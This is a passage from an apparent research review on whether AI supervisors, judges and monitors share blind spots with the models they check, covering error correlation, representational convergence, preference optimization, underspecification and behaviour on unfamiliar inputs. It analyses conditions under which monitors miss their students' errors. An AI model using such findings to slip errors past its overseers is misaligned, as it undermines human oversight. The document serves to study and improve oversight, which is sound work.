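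This weakens P2, the premise that models with similar representations make similar mistakes. A direct comparison in the same paper weakens it too. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues plotted representational similarity, measured by CKA, against error consistency for ResNet-50 and six other models. The two were not well correlated, though six models are too few to settle the matter. They suspect that CKA responds to geometric differences that don't affect the models' answers.

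#### What a weaker but different model adds

Adding a less accurate model to a more accurate one can improve the combined result if the two are different enough. Adding a zero-shot CLIP model with an accuracy of 63.3% to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. But the benefit disappears when the gap in accuracy is too large. Meta Pseudo Labels, the most accurate model in the study, was right on 90.2% of images alone but only 89.0% when combined with ResNet-50.

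The same figures show that ResNet-50, as the stronger model's supervisor, would have the right answer for about a fifth of that model's errors. For every such case, though, it would be wrong on eight or nine images that the stronger model got right.

#### Similarity on one kind of input and on another

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one image dataset are also relatively similar on others. They used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of models on each of 23 datasets. The average correlation between two datasets was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs was mostly consistent, but medical images and aircraft were often exceptions. A comparison of a supervisor and student on everyday photographs may therefore not hold for medical scans.

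The training objective affected how well rankings carried over between datasets more than architecture or model size did. Rankings carried over best among self-supervised models and worst between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's representation to particular categories, which fit some datasets poorly. The effects of objective and training data are hard to separate because only the models trained on captions had learned from the largest datasets.

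They also found that many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations on ImageNet. On narrower datasets, such as one of flowers, no pair was both accurate and dissimilar. If the same holds for language models, a developer would find it easier to get models that are both capable and different from each other on broad tasks than on narrow ones. However, the study compared the models' overall accuracies, not which images they got wrong, so it provides little evidence about shared errors.

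#### Newer evidence from AI judges

More recent studies test language models as judges, which is closer to oversight. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system in which some models propose verdicts on claims and an auditor reviews them. The researchers expected an auditor from the Gemma family to share fewer errors with a judge from the Qwen family, but it did not. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more like the Gemma judge's than like a smaller Qwen judge's.

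The measured difference in errors was a better guide to the gain than the model family. The researchers tried six versions of the system as replacements for a single judge. Gains ranged from 10 points for the version whose errors were least consistent with the judge's (0.34) to 3 points for the version whose errors were most consistent (0.65). Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a more decisive one produced the most useful difference. The researchers acknowledge that six versions and two judges are a small sample.

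*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that using judges from different model families only sometimes made their errors less alike, and that changing only the random seed had little effect. Two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Groups of similar judges can also outvote the rest. On RewardBench, the majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one such group would have corrected 150 of them, though a developer would first need to know which group to remove.

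When forecasts from several models are combined, the independence of a model's errors may matter more than its accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports on a statistical method that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. The weights had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were, and almost none with how accurate it was. With so few models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

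### Preference optimization

Preference optimization makes a model more likely to give the kind of reply that people or another model preferred in pairwise comparisons. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) claim in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that this step causes correlated errors. They simulated markets in which ten language-model agents bet on which of two answers to a question was right. An agent bought shares in an answer when its confidence in that answer exceeded the market price, so the price combined the agents' beliefs. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

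When all ten agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, their errors had an average correlation of 0.70. Ten such agents are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones by the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, no better than a single agent (70.2%), and using 40 agents did not help. Begin and colleagues then tested four model families outside the market. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. A supervisor from another family would therefore reduce the overlap in errors but leave much of it.

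To find the cause, they compared models before and after preference optimization:

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

This is a good design for a causal claim because the two versions differ by the preference optimization step. The result also holds for models from two laboratories and at two sizes. The first row is the weakest evidence because that model did little better than guessing at the start.

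But each of these correlations is between repeated answers from one model, not between different models. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Two sets of its answers have an error correlation of 0.16. If training makes it always give what was already its most common answer to each question, that correlation rises to 1. Its error correlation with a second model, which is usually right on a half of the questions unrelated to the first model's half, stays at zero.

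The experiments therefore show that preference optimization makes a model repeat its own errors more reliably, but not that it makes models from different companies err alike. Such an effect would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity rises more steeply among instruction-tuned models, but a direct test would have to measure the correlation between two families' errors before and after this training. The result matters most when the supervisor is a copy of its student, because the copy becomes less likely to catch an error by answering differently on a second attempt.

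A developer could avoid the effect by using a supervisor trained without preference optimization, but accuracy would be about 10 points lower for the larger Tulu model and 2 points lower for the smaller one. Begin and colleagues also tried to make the copies of Llama differ. Sampling some agents' answers more randomly than others' reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, and market accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.0%. Giving the agents different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation to 0.44, and accuracy was 73.2%. The margins of error are several points wide, so neither change in accuracy is certain. Random variation helps only if the model sometimes gives the right answer.

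### Human supervisors

People and neural networks learn from different experiences, so their blind spots may still differ even if models grow more alike. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used error consistency to compare people with 16 image networks on outline drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero on the drawings and the mixed pictures, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not err more like people. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, which may help explain why their errors were so alike.

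In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of them but still failed on different images than people did. In many cases, this difference in errors shrank when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times larger. This supports the convergence argument because it suggests that models trained on more images make more humanlike errors.

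Newer comparisons still find a gap between people's errors and models' errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data after grouping the images by how difficult people found them. People shared more errors with one another than almost any model shared with them. Models that combine vision and language were the most consistently human-like, and on moderately distorted images, several models' choices of wrong answer were close to people's. On *LAION-C* (2025), a harder set of altered images, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared error patterns on six tests of chart reading. Every model's pattern resembled people's much less than the patterns of two random groups of people resembled each other.

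The trend over time is hard to judge from error consistency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a person is wrong on 20% of images and a model on 1%, and the person is also wrong on every image the model gets wrong. Their error consistency is only 0.08, even though the person would catch none of the model's errors by relying on their own answers. If their errors were unrelated, the person would be wrong on only 20% of the images the model gets wrong. A low value for a very accurate model therefore doesn't prove that human supervisors would catch its errors. Researchers should report the share of the model's errors that people also make.

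Human supervisors may also differ less from their students in language than in vision. Language models learn from what people write and pick up people's misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests for. A human reviewer may therefore hold the same false belief as the student.

The gap in accuracy between people and networks has narrowed as models have improved. In the 2020 silhouette test, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%, so human supervisors would have been more capable than the networks as well as different from them. In a second study a year later, the best models had caught up with people on most kinds of altered image. Both studies showed each picture for only a fifth of a second, and a reviewer with more time would do better. The studies recorded people's own answers, so they provide evidence about errors but not about how well people check a model's work.

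### Whether the differences will last

Defenders of convergence can reply that most of these differences come from narrow or unusual training, which developers of general-purpose systems are abandoning. Huh and colleagues note that systems such as GPT-4V and Gemini already handle both text and images. Their hypothesis also implies that a developer who wants the best language model should also train it on images, and they cite a report from OpenAI that doing so improved performance on text. If every developer follows this advice, supervisors and students will share more of their training inputs and tasks. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, and that trend could then continue.

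The image classifiers CLIP and ALIGN made unusual errors in 2021 partly because few other models had learned from web captions. A supervisor trained on such captions today would differ less from a student trained on similar data.

This reply is a prediction about what developers will do when they want the most capable general system. They could still train a supervisor on other data, but they would then have to leave out some of what makes current models capable. The comparisons at equal accuracy understate this loss of capability, because they used classifiers that were right on about 76% of images when the best reached 90%. There may be no supervisor that is as accurate as a student at the limit of current ability but trained very differently.

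A specialized supervisor, which falls under Huh and colleagues' exception for special-purpose systems, might differ from a general-purpose student without losing much capability. A model built to find security flaws in code, for example, could be highly capable at that task. But it would check only for those flaws, and the developer would still need a general supervisor for errors that nobody had anticipated.

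## Tests on rare and unfamiliar inputs

Unanticipated errors are especially likely on inputs that the training data hardly cover, but most of the evidence that models converge comes from common inputs such as captioned photographs and exam questions. One objection is that training constrains a model only where it supplies many examples, so two models may agree about common inputs because training on the same plentiful data corrected both, and still treat rare inputs quite differently. Huh and colleagues allow for this, since they derive convergence only for models with sufficient data and optimization.

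If the objection is right, a developer can't infer from high alignment on common inputs that a supervisor will miss its student's rarer errors. But models might also fail in the same way on rare inputs, and a supervisor would then be worse at catching those errors than the measurements suggest.

### What a small sample leaves open

In the derivation for contrastive learners, a network's representation depends on how often events occur together. Suppose that a training set is a random sample of the world, in which a pair of events should occur together *c* times. The actual count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about √*c*, so its typical relative error is:

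√*c* / *c* = 1/√*c*

| Expected sightings | Typical relative error | Typical range of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 to 10,100 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 to 110 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 to 6 |

In the four-event world, snow and sledge occurred together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance. Two unrelated events that are expected to occur together 4 times can easily do so 6 times, and a network trained on that sample would represent them as just as closely related as snow and sledge.

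A supervisor is more likely to catch such a mistake if it learned from different data than the student did. Suppose two unrelated events are expected to occur together 4 times in a sample, and a model wrongly treats them as related if they occur together 7 or more times. This happens in 11% of samples. A supervisor that learned from a separate sample will share only 11% of the student's mistakes of this kind, while one that learned from the same sample will share all of them. If the events were expected to occur together 100 times and the threshold rose in proportion to 175, neither model would be likely to make the mistake.

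Most pairs of models share some, but not all, of their training data. If two samples of equal size share a fraction *f* of their content, the correlation between their counting errors is *f*, because only the shared part affects both errors. For models from the major developers, *f* may be high, since much of their training text is the same. Scarce data therefore make errors on rare inputs likely, but they cause models to disagree only to the extent that their training data differ.

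Collecting more data shifts the problem to rarer events. A training set 100 times larger would turn 4 sightings of an event into 400 and reduce the typical error from 50% to 5%. But it would also include many events that the smaller set had missed, and those that appeared only 4 times would have the same 50% error.

Real networks generalize between similar inputs instead of keeping a separate count for each pair of events. A network trained on few examples of the word "toboggan" can use what it has learned about sledges. This reduces the sampling error, but the result depends on which things the network treats as similar, and that can vary with its design, its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Models trained on the same data can therefore still differ on rare inputs.

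*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found this pattern by comparing the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different random seeds. The models' predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on infrequent tokens and content words. After this early convergence, the predictions diverged. Larger models then converged again faster, while the smaller ones never did. The result supports both the objection and P1, although it concerns outputs rather than representations.

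*PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Apart from a few outliers, training followed a highly consistent course whatever the seed. Models trained with different seeds differ more when researchers test them on inputs chosen to be unlike their training data.

### Models that differ only outside the standard test

In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

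On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of items on average. So when a typical copy got an item wrong, another also got it wrong at least 78% of the time. All 100 copies failed the same 526 of the 9,815 items, though some of these had doubtful labels.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The table gives accuracies for some of the pairs where a shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

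| Sentence | What it does not imply | Lowest of 100 copies | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0% | 3% |

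The 100 models differed widely on some unfamiliar inputs and all did badly on others. If the worst model on the first kind of sentence were the student and the best were its supervisor, the supervisor would catch about two-thirds of the student's errors. On the passive sentences in the third row, even the best model could catch only about 4% of the errors of a student that failed them all.

The copies differ because they learned different rules, not because of random noise. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on word-overlap sentences used syntax, while those that failed treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Both rules worked about equally well on the standard test, so small chance differences in training determined which one a copy learned.

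*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls training underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule, so identically trained models should all have the same defect. One of its examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. A supervisor trained on the same pictures would probably rely on the ink too.

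D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to train 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a stronger image classifier pretrained on many more images. They tested the copies on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others if both models in a pair are equally accurate.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Images on which two copies disagree | Share of one copy's errors on which the other gives the same wrong answer |
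|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 34% to 67% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 31% to 66% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 54% to 77% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 47% to 74% |

Two copies of ResNet-50 agree on 49.1% of ObjectNet images, but each is right on only 25.9%. They must therefore give the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of all images, which is 31% of each copy's errors.

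Models disagree much more on ObjectNet, and D'Amour and colleagues take this as evidence of underspecification. But the models also make many more errors there, and the share of errors on which a supervisor would repeat the student's wrong answer may hardly have changed. The added disagreement does give developers a clearer warning, because a supervisor that suddenly disagrees with half of its student's answers shows that something is wrong, even when its own answers are no better.

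Medical models showed similar differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and accuracy differed more from one model to the next on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, was about the same for two of the models on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

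More recent work confirms that standard tests can hide such differences. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech-recognition system built on a language model. The runs differed only in the order of the data and in which units were randomly switched off during training. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice, so choosing a supervisor by its standard test score would have selected the worst one for unfamiliar speech.

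*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found an even sharper split among networks that learned to add numbers and were then tested on longer ones. Some runs succeeded and others failed, although only the random seed differed. The paper attributes some apparently sudden improvements in larger networks to a gradual change in the proportion of runs that succeed.

A panel of supervisors in which any member can block an answer would help with such a split. Suppose 30% of training runs learn the right rule and the student comes from a run that didn't. A single supervisor trained with another seed has a 70% chance of missing the rule too, while the chance that all five members of a panel miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But extra seeds don't help with inputs like the passive sentences, on which practically every run fails.

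### Scientific models on unfamiliar structures

The most detailed comparison of representations on familiar and unfamiliar inputs comes from chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms, some take molecules written as strings of characters, and others take protein sequences or structures. The study also includes general-purpose language models.

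They compared the models' last hidden layers on 50,000 structures from each of several datasets, using four measures:

- Centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment measures whether two models agree on which structures are closest to each other. It is a local measure, based here on 25 neighbors.
- Distance correlation compares the distances between all pairs of structures, so it is a global measure.
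- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent numbers a model needs to describe how its vectors vary.
- Information imbalance takes each structure's nearest neighbor in model *A* and looks up where it ranks among that structure's neighbors in model *B*.

The last measure is the least familiar. For *N* structures it is approximately:

imbalance from *A* to *B* = 2 × (average rank in *B* of the nearest neighbor in *A*) / *N*

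If the models are unrelated, the average rank is about *N*/2 and the imbalance is 1. If *A*'s neighborhoods predict *B*'s almost perfectly, the imbalance is close to 0. The imbalance can be low in one direction and high in the other, which indicates that one model's representation contains most of the information in the other's but not the reverse.

#### Familiar structures

The models were often aligned even when they took different kinds of input. Models that read molecules as strings were more closely aligned with models that read atomic coordinates than language models were with vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. Alignment between models of protein sequences and models of protein structures was nearly twice as strong as in the best-aligned pairs of string and coordinate models for small molecules.

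Edamadaka and colleagues used inorganic materials from the OMat24 dataset as familiar inputs, since most of the coordinate-based models had trained on it. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another. Training data mattered more than architecture, since models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets.

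The MACE-OFF family of models was an exception to the rule that strong models are alike. On small molecules, it predicted energies well, but its representation aligned only weakly with those of other accurate models. The researchers suspect that this representation is useful mainly for molecules of that kind, because a rival did much better on a more varied test. A supervisor can therefore be accurate within a narrow subject and still differ from other accurate models, but this may reduce its general ability.

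#### Unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar inputs from OMol25, a dataset that contains large, complex molecules unlike inorganic materials. Almost all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The models now grouped by architecture instead of training data. The researchers conclude that the models had collapsed onto a common representation that lacks the features needed to describe these molecules.

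This conflicts with the simple form of the objection, which predicts that models will differ where they lack data. It also affects how a developer should choose a supervisor. A supervisor trained on other data is more likely to differ from its student on familiar inputs, whereas a different architecture matters more on unfamiliar ones.

The collapse was only partial. Although global similarity rose on the unfamiliar molecules, local alignment was lower than on the familiar materials. These results are compatible because if the nearest neighbor in one model ranks 500th out of 50,000 in another, the imbalance is only 0.02, even though the two models may share none of their 25 nearest neighbors. The models apparently arranged the molecules similarly overall but differed in which ones they placed closest together.

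The evidence that the common representation contains little information is also indirect. Information imbalance compares two models with each other, not with the molecules, so the researchers infer the missing information from the models' poor performance. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at about 10 for both datasets, so this measure shows no loss. Some models were also familiar with this kind of molecule, because the large UMA models had trained on OMol data. The researchers also averaged each model's vectors over all the atoms in a structure, which removes some of the detail on which models might differ and could have contributed to the result.

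The study also didn't test whether two models predict the same wrong energy for the same molecule, so it supports a shared blind spot only if similar representations lead to similar errors (P2). In the closest parallel among language models, representations were more alike on reasoning problems that most of the models failed, but models with similar representations didn't always give the same answer.

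### What networks do when they recognize little

A neural network produces an output even when an input is unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this output often approaches a constant, usually close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, that answer is a 70% probability of a cat, whatever the picture.

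Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Across different architectures and three training objectives, the models tended toward a constant output as inputs became less familiar. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the way each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. Familiar inputs lie mostly in the directions to which the weights respond, and unfamiliar ones lie partly outside them. Each layer therefore passes on less of the signal from an unfamiliar input, until the added constants largely determine the output.

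Suppose that a student and its supervisor are both trained to judge whether solutions are correct, and that 70% of the solutions in their training data were correct. Both would tend to give a very unfamiliar solution a 70% chance of being correct. They would then both approve it whether it was right or wrong, even if they had different designs and different starting weights. Their agreement would reflect only how often solutions were correct in training.

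A developer can detect this fallback from the supervisor's probabilities, which would hardly vary between solutions, but not from its verdicts alone. A developer could also make the fallback safer by training the supervisor to predict rewards. Kang and colleagues trained some models to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With the same rewards for approving solutions, a supervisor that fell back to its constant would predict 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, for approval. This is lower than the 0 for declining, so it would decline to judge the unfamiliar solution. Kang and colleagues report surprisingly good results for this approach in classification.

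They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they can't yet say exactly when the trend will hold. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and on rangoli, a South Asian form of decorative art, neither of which is an ImageNet category. The classifiers spread these images over many unrelated labels instead of giving one constant answer. The two results may be compatible, because if a network gives hundreds of categories almost the same probability, tiny differences between images will decide which label comes first.

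*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains why some networks approach a constant while others produce ever larger errors. Outputs that must be probabilities can't grow without limit, and some common designs also keep activations within bounds. If a network without such bounds predicts an unlimited quantity from a few numbers, nothing stops its error from growing.

Their simplest example is a network trained to square numbers between −3 and 3. If its units respond in straight lines, its output beyond 3 follows a line close to 6*x* − 9, so at 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. If its units level off instead, its output settles near 20 on one side of the training range and near 23 on the other. A supervisor that extends the same line as its student will confirm the wrong answer of 27, while a supervisor whose units level off will dispute it. As with the scientific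 models, architecture matters most for inputs beyond the training data.

Rocha and colleagues consider the constant answer more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than a wild one. They also tested groups of separately trained networks on inputs far from the training data. For 56.3% of these inputs, a model that had found the underlying rule could have determined the answer from the training data. The networks had not found the rule and confidently gave wrong answers.

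### When to expect disagreement

These results suggest that models disagree when an unfamiliar input still activates features they have learned and the training data were compatible with several rules for using those features. HANS uses ordinary words and ObjectNet shows ordinary objects, so each model had a rule to apply, but not always the same one. Models are more likely to make the same mistake when the data favor one wrong rule, or when the input is so strange that few learned features respond to it. OMol25 and Kang and colleagues' most distorted images are examples of the second case. This explanation fits most of the studies, but nobody designed them to test it, and the rangoli images don't fit it neatly.

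A student and its supervisor can also both fail to recognize that an input is unfamiliar. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves this for an idealized case. If a feature never varies in training and is unrelated to the label, a representation that keeps only what the task requires will contain no information about that feature. Suppose a student and supervisor learn to identify animals only from daytime photographs. Neither needs to represent the time of day, so neither can use it to tell that a night photograph is unlike its training data. Real networks usually keep more than the minimum, and general-purpose models train on far more varied data, so the theorem applies most directly to supervisors trained on a narrow range of data.

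Greater capability may reduce the disagreement that helps a supervisor. Copies of BiT disagreed with one another on ObjectNet half as often as copies of ResNet-50 did. Some of this reduction is welcome, since BiT was right twice as often. But the figures don't show whether two BiT copies that were both wrong were more or less likely to give the same answer than two ResNet-50 copies that were both wrong.

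Most of these experiments used image classifiers, scientific models or small language models, and none had one large language model grade another. *Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer, describing a judge that learns to tell successful from unsuccessful attempts by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers measured how often the judge ranks a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would score 0.5.

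Unfamiliar tasks lowered the judge's score much more than unfamiliar agents did. The judge scored about 0.86 on agents it had seen in training. On an unfamiliar agent, it scored 0.795 after training on attempts by one other agent and 0.835 after training on attempts by two. But on unfamiliar sets of tasks, its score fell to that of an untrained version or lower, however many sets it had trained on. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge and the agents failed on the same tasks. To find out, researchers would have to test both on unfamiliar tasks and record how often the judge approves the agents' failures.
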